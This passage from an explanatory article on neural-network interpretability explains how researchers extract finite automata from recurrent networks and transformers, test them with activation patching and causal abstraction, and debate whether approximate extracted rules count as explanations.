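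The decoders did much better when Michalenko and colleagues merged some of the automaton's states. Their procedure tries every pair of states, merges the pair that improves the decoder most, and repeats. Fewer states are always easier to tell apart, and with a single state every decoder is perfect, so they compared the results with random mergers. The chosen mergers improved the decoders more than random ones did, and a few were usually enough.

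Many of the mergers made sense. For a language of simple email addresses, the automaton has two states that read runs of the letters a to d at different places in the address. The procedure merged these states early, as if the network treated both runs alike. For a language of dates, the procedure tended to merge states that occur at the same position in the string.

Michalenko and colleagues also checked the transitions. They took the automaton state decoded from the current hidden state, applied the automaton's rule for the next symbol, and compared the result with the state decoded from the next hidden state. For the language of strings with an even number of b's, a decoder that always confused "even" with "odd" would get every transition right despite getting every state wrong. After a few mergers of automaton states, accuracy was generally high for both states and transitions.

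In a smallest automaton, for any two states, some ending is accepted from one but not the other, so a coarser machine that merges them accepts some strings outside the language. If the network rejects those strings, its hidden states must still contain the distinction in a form that the decoders missed. If it accepts them, the coarser machine correctly reflects an error in the network. Decoding accuracy alone does not show which is the case. It also does not show whether the network uses the decoded information, since Michalenko and colleagues did not change the hidden states and measure the effect.

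### Correct answers without the automaton's steps

A network can match an automaton's behaviour without following its transitions, and transformers are the clearest example. A typical transformer has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it cannot carry out every transition in sequence, one per layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length.

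Take parity, here whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Instead of following the two-state automaton symbol by symbol, a transformer can use at least two shortcuts:

- **Combining instructions.** Treat each 1 as "change" and each 0 as "stay". The string 1011 becomes change, stay, change, change. The first pair combines to "change" and the second to "stay", and together they give "change", so the number of 1s is odd. Each layer doubles the length that one instruction covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.
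- **Counting.** Attention can average over all positions at once, which gives the number of 1s in a single layer. The rest of the layer then only has to convert this number to "odd" or "even".

Instructions can be combined for every finite automaton, because each symbol acts as a table giving the next state for every current state, and applying two tables in sequence has the same effect as applying a single table. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can therefore simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. For a large class of automata, called solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. These automata can be broken down into counters that return to zero after reaching a maximum and memories that a symbol can overwrite.

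The proofs show that shortcuts exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using random strings of 100 symbols. On every task, the best of 20 networks was more than 99 per cent accurate, so the correct automaton would have a fidelity of at least 99 per cent to these networks on such strings.

The agreement broke down when the test strings changed. For parity, the networks became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from the 50 per cent used in training. Liu and colleagues then sorted the test strings by their count of 1s and found that the networks failed on counts that had been rare in training. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 random strings of 100 symbols contain more than seventy 1s, so a network that learns from examples which counts are odd has few examples of the highest counts. Accuracy also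 fell on longer strings. LSTMs made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer that Liu and colleagues had trained to write out the intermediate states and to attend mainly to recent positions.

Liu and colleagues call counting one possible explanation, and they do not claim that the trained networks follow the constructions in their proofs. But counting accounts for errors that the two-state automaton does not predict. In the state "even", the automaton responds to a 1 in the same way after 4 earlier 1s as after 90. A network that relies on the total number of 1s may have learned the correct output for 5 but not for 91.

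### Two mechanisms for one automaton

A single automaton can also describe networks that work in different ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and give the current order after each one. An automaton that solves this task needs one state for each possible order, which means six states for three objects and 120 for five.

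They listed four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out where in the network each would make the current order readable:

| Algorithm | How it works | Where the order becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more rearrangement in each layer | One more position in each layer |
| Parallel | Computes the whole result in a fixed number of layers | All positions in the same layer |
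| Associative | Combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements | Twice as many positions in each layer |
| Parity-associative | Computes the parity first, then the rest as in the associative algorithm | Parity early at all positions, the full order as in the associative algorithm |

The parity here is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps of two objects. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

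To find out which algorithm the networks used, Li and colleagues trained linear decoders on each layer and used activation patching. For the patching, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the final order was different, then ran the network on the changed sequence. As it ran, they replaced the activations in one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, with those from the original sequence. If the network then gave the original answer, the replaced activations must have carried the relevant information.

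Some networks showed the pattern of the associative algorithm and others that of the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of sequential simulation or of a fully parallel solution. Sometimes two networks learned different mechanisms when only the order of their training examples differed. Preliminary training could also influence which mechanism a network learned, as networks that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative one.

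In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. Clustering these activations could recover all six states of the automaton, but the network did not move from state to state as the automaton does.

The six-state automaton describes both kinds of network on sequences of the training length, but the networks differ on longer sequences. Associative networks generally stayed correct for longer. Parity-associative networks began to get the full order wrong while still tending to get its parity right. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps to predict when a network will fail and what kind of error it will make.

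Li and colleagues warn that the patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for each algorithm. The patterns are stronger evidence against sequential simulation than for any specific alternative.

### Testing whether the network uses a state

Activation patching is an intervention, meaning that a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect. Jacobsson pointed out in 2006 that simulated systems such as neural networks are ideal for this. A researcher can restart such a system from exactly the same state, change one quantity, and see what follows, whereas a biologist who finds that the levels of two enzymes rise together may struggle to tell which causes the other.

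It is harder to decide what a change inside the network corresponds to in the machine. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory of causal abstraction for this. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result. One is to change the network, run it and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. The other is to make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that. In symbols,

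τ(Run(*L* after change *i*)) = Run(*H* after change ω(*i*)).

*L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm decides whether the left pair matches, decides the same for the right pair, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works in this way, a researcher can run it on two inputs:

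- circle, circle and star, star: both pairs match, so the answer is "yes";
- circle, square and star, moon: neither pair matches, so the answer is also "yes".

The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations thought to represent the left pair's result with those from the second run. The algorithm now has "different" on the left and "same" on the right, so it predicts "no". If the network also answers "no", it cannot have copied that answer from either original run, because both answers were "yes". The share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer is its interchange-intervention accuracy.

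Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no separate groups of units represented the two results. They found both results after rotating the space of activations, so each result corresponded to a combination of many units.

For recurrent networks, swapping the complete hidden state is a much weaker test. After the swap, the network continues exactly as if it had read the other string, so a machine that predicts the network's answers on all strings passes automatically. The test becomes informative when the researcher changes only part of the hidden state or replaces it with the centre of its cluster. Replacing it with the centre should make no difference if the cluster is really one state.

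### Fifteen transformers with a known source

*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, by Abdullah X, tests all three claims on transformers trained on data from a known machine. X first posted the study in May 2026. The figures below come from a revision from about October 2026, which replaced the study's design and main results.

The source is a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. It has three versions with the same transition probabilities, but the states are harder to observe in each successive version. The most common symbol in state 1 has a probability of 78 per cent in the easy version, 45 per cent in the medium one and 24 per cent in the hard one. In the hard version, every state produces every symbol at least 13 per cent of the time.

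X trained five two-layer transformers on each version. All 15 predicted the source almost equally well, coming within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

To look for the four states inside the transformers, X grouped the activations after the second layer into four clusters by k-means, and matched each cluster to a state using the true labels. X then counted the moves between clusters on new sequences and compared them with the source's transition probabilities. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, so lower numbers are better:

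| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

On the easy version, transformers with random weights did almost as well as trained ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The low error is therefore not evidence that training created the four states, although without the untrained column it would look like the best evidence that the transformers had learned the machine. The untrained transformers probably did well because their activations at each position still contain the latest symbol, which usually reveals the source's state in the easy version. Kolen's clusters in untrained recurrent networks also arose from recent symbols.

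The recovered transitions show an effect of learning only in the medium version, where training lowered the error in all five runs. In the hard version, the clusters did no better than random states, although the transformers predicted the source almost perfectly. Good predictions therefore did not guarantee that the transformers contained four usable states.

X also found that knowing the current cluster reduced uncertainty about the next one by 0.104 nats in the easy version, 0.032 in the medium one and almost nothing in the hard one. Adding the previous cluster reduced it by only another 0.011 nats in the easy version and 0.005 in the medium one, so a machine that remembers only its current state loses little information. With a different set of transition probabilities, the recovery error again rose with difficulty, from 0.158 in the easy version to 0.324 in the medium one and 0.466 in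 the hard one.

Two interventions tested whether the clusters matter for the output. In an activation swap, X replaced the activations at one position with activations from another sequence, from either the same cluster or a different one. If a cluster works as a single state, a swap within it should change the output little. In state forcing, X replaced the activations with the centre of a cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the corresponding state.

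| Version | Output change, same cluster | Output change, different cluster | Distance from target, no forcing | Distance, right centre | Distance, wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, swaps between clusters changed the output far more than swaps within a cluster, and only the right centre moved the output towards the target. The clusters therefore contain information that affects the output. But even with the right centre, the output stayed well short of the target, so a cluster's centre is only a rough substitute for a state. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres worked equally well, so the identity of the state made no detectable difference.

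These results do not establish what information the transformers use. If the clusters mostly reflect the latest symbol, a swap between clusters usually changes that symbol too, and that alone could change the output. A stricter test would swap activations that follow the same symbol but belong to different clusters. X also gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to name the clusters, neither of which is available for an unfamiliar network.

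### Mappings that fit any algorithm

X's k-means mapping is simple. A more complicated mapping might find states that k-means misses, but it might also find states that the network does not have.

Geiger and colleagues recount a version of this problem from philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that loose definitions of computation become trivial, because if any labelling is allowed, someone could label a rock's successive physical states with an automaton's successive states and say that the rock runs the automaton. One response was to require a causal match too, so that changing a part of the object has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the automaton.

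Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even this requirement becomes trivial if the mapping is unrestricted. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that:

- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
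- the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers.

Because the activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can recover the inputs used in a swap, find the answer the algorithm would give, and set the activations so that the network produces it. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm that the explanation attributes to the network.

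Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be found in practice. They trained mappings on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the receiver. With flexible mappings, models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, even though they could not do the task.

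The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, so their scores reflected what it had learned. On the task with two pairs of shapes, linear mappings also located the results in the earlier layers of a small network, whereas flexible mappings located them in every layer.

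A mapping that exists may still be hard to find. A third algorithm for the shapes task copies the first shape and computes the rest in one step. Even the flexible mappings stayed at about 50 per cent for this algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest their mappings were too small. They also stress that the theorem does not guarantee that a mapping learned from some inputs will work on others.

Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the problem but may miss real structure, since some networks store information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a mapping to allow. Michalenko and colleagues' comparison is more valuable for this reason, because their flexible decoders did no better than the linear ones.

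Rules extracted from a recurrent network can also match its behaviour without explaining how it computes if the regions of its state space are very small. Similarly, a prefix tree whose states have not been merged fits any record of a network's behaviour, whatever happens inside the network.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm when a mapping between the two passes every intervention, because such a mapping gives control over the network. But they don't think every such implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a mapping that works like a lookup table for old inputs is unlikely to do that.

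### Can approximate rules be an explanation?

Some researchers doubt that extracted rules can give much insight. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that symbolic rules only approximate a network's behaviour, because the process that produces it does not follow such rules. The one-unit network from the earlier sections partly supports him. Its 35-state machine is exact, but the network repeats one calculation for every b instead of moving through a list of 35 states. The transformers trained on X's hard source also support him, since they predicted almost perfectly without four usable states.

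But Smolensky's view does not fit every network. Casey proved that networks that tolerate noise must have separate regions for the automaton's states. The networks that Li and colleagues studied seem to follow a procedure that is easy to write as rules, such as "combine each group of rearrangements with the group before it". Unlike the automaton's rules, which specify only the correct answer, these rules describe how the network reaches it.

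Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 to explaining black-box models used for important decisions, because an explanation that does not fully match the model can mislead. For example, someone who saw the two-state automaton agree with one of the parity networks on ordinary strings might trust the network on strings with unusually many 1s, where it fails.

A machine that agrees perfectly with a network's behaviour can still mislead readers about how the network computes. The minimised game-playing machines reproduced the recorded play but made it look as if the policies were reacting to the screen. An inaccurate machine can also be informative. Watrous and Kuhn's automata, for example, revealed the kind of error a faulty network made.

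Geiger and colleagues defend approximate explanations. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for pairs of shapes, except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. A more exact description would list this exception as part of the algorithm. Under the simpler description, the network misrepresents this pair, which explains its wrong answer. This description may also better predict what the network will do with untested shapes.

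By this standard, the two-state automaton is a poor explanation of the parity networks, because it predicts no errors on unusual strings. The rule "count the 1s, then look up whether the total is odd" is also approximate, but it predicts where the errors will occur. A higher-level explanation can therefore leave out many details and still be useful, as long as it keeps the variables that the network's behaviour in new cases depends on.

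Jacobsson makes a different defence, which applies even to rules that nobody can read. He compares an extracted machine to a simulation of hot plasma with millions of variables. No physicist understands the whole simulation, but a physicist can use it to find out whether a certain magnetic field will keep the plasma stable, and the answer is easy to understand. He argues that an unreadable machine can likewise be useful as a "proxy" for answering questions about the network.

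A finite automaton is useful because it lets us answer some questions that we cannot answer by running the network. Weiss and colleagues extracted a 441-state automaton for lists in square brackets. It is too large to read, but a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether it accepts any string with an unclosed bracket, even though there are infinitely many strings to check.

However, the answer applies to the automaton and may not hold for the network, as the apparent false alarms for Mayr and colleagues' cruise-control network showed. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, a researcher can run that string on the network to see whether the network accepts it too. If the automaton accepts none, the researcher has no string to test and has to rely on the automaton matching the network closely.
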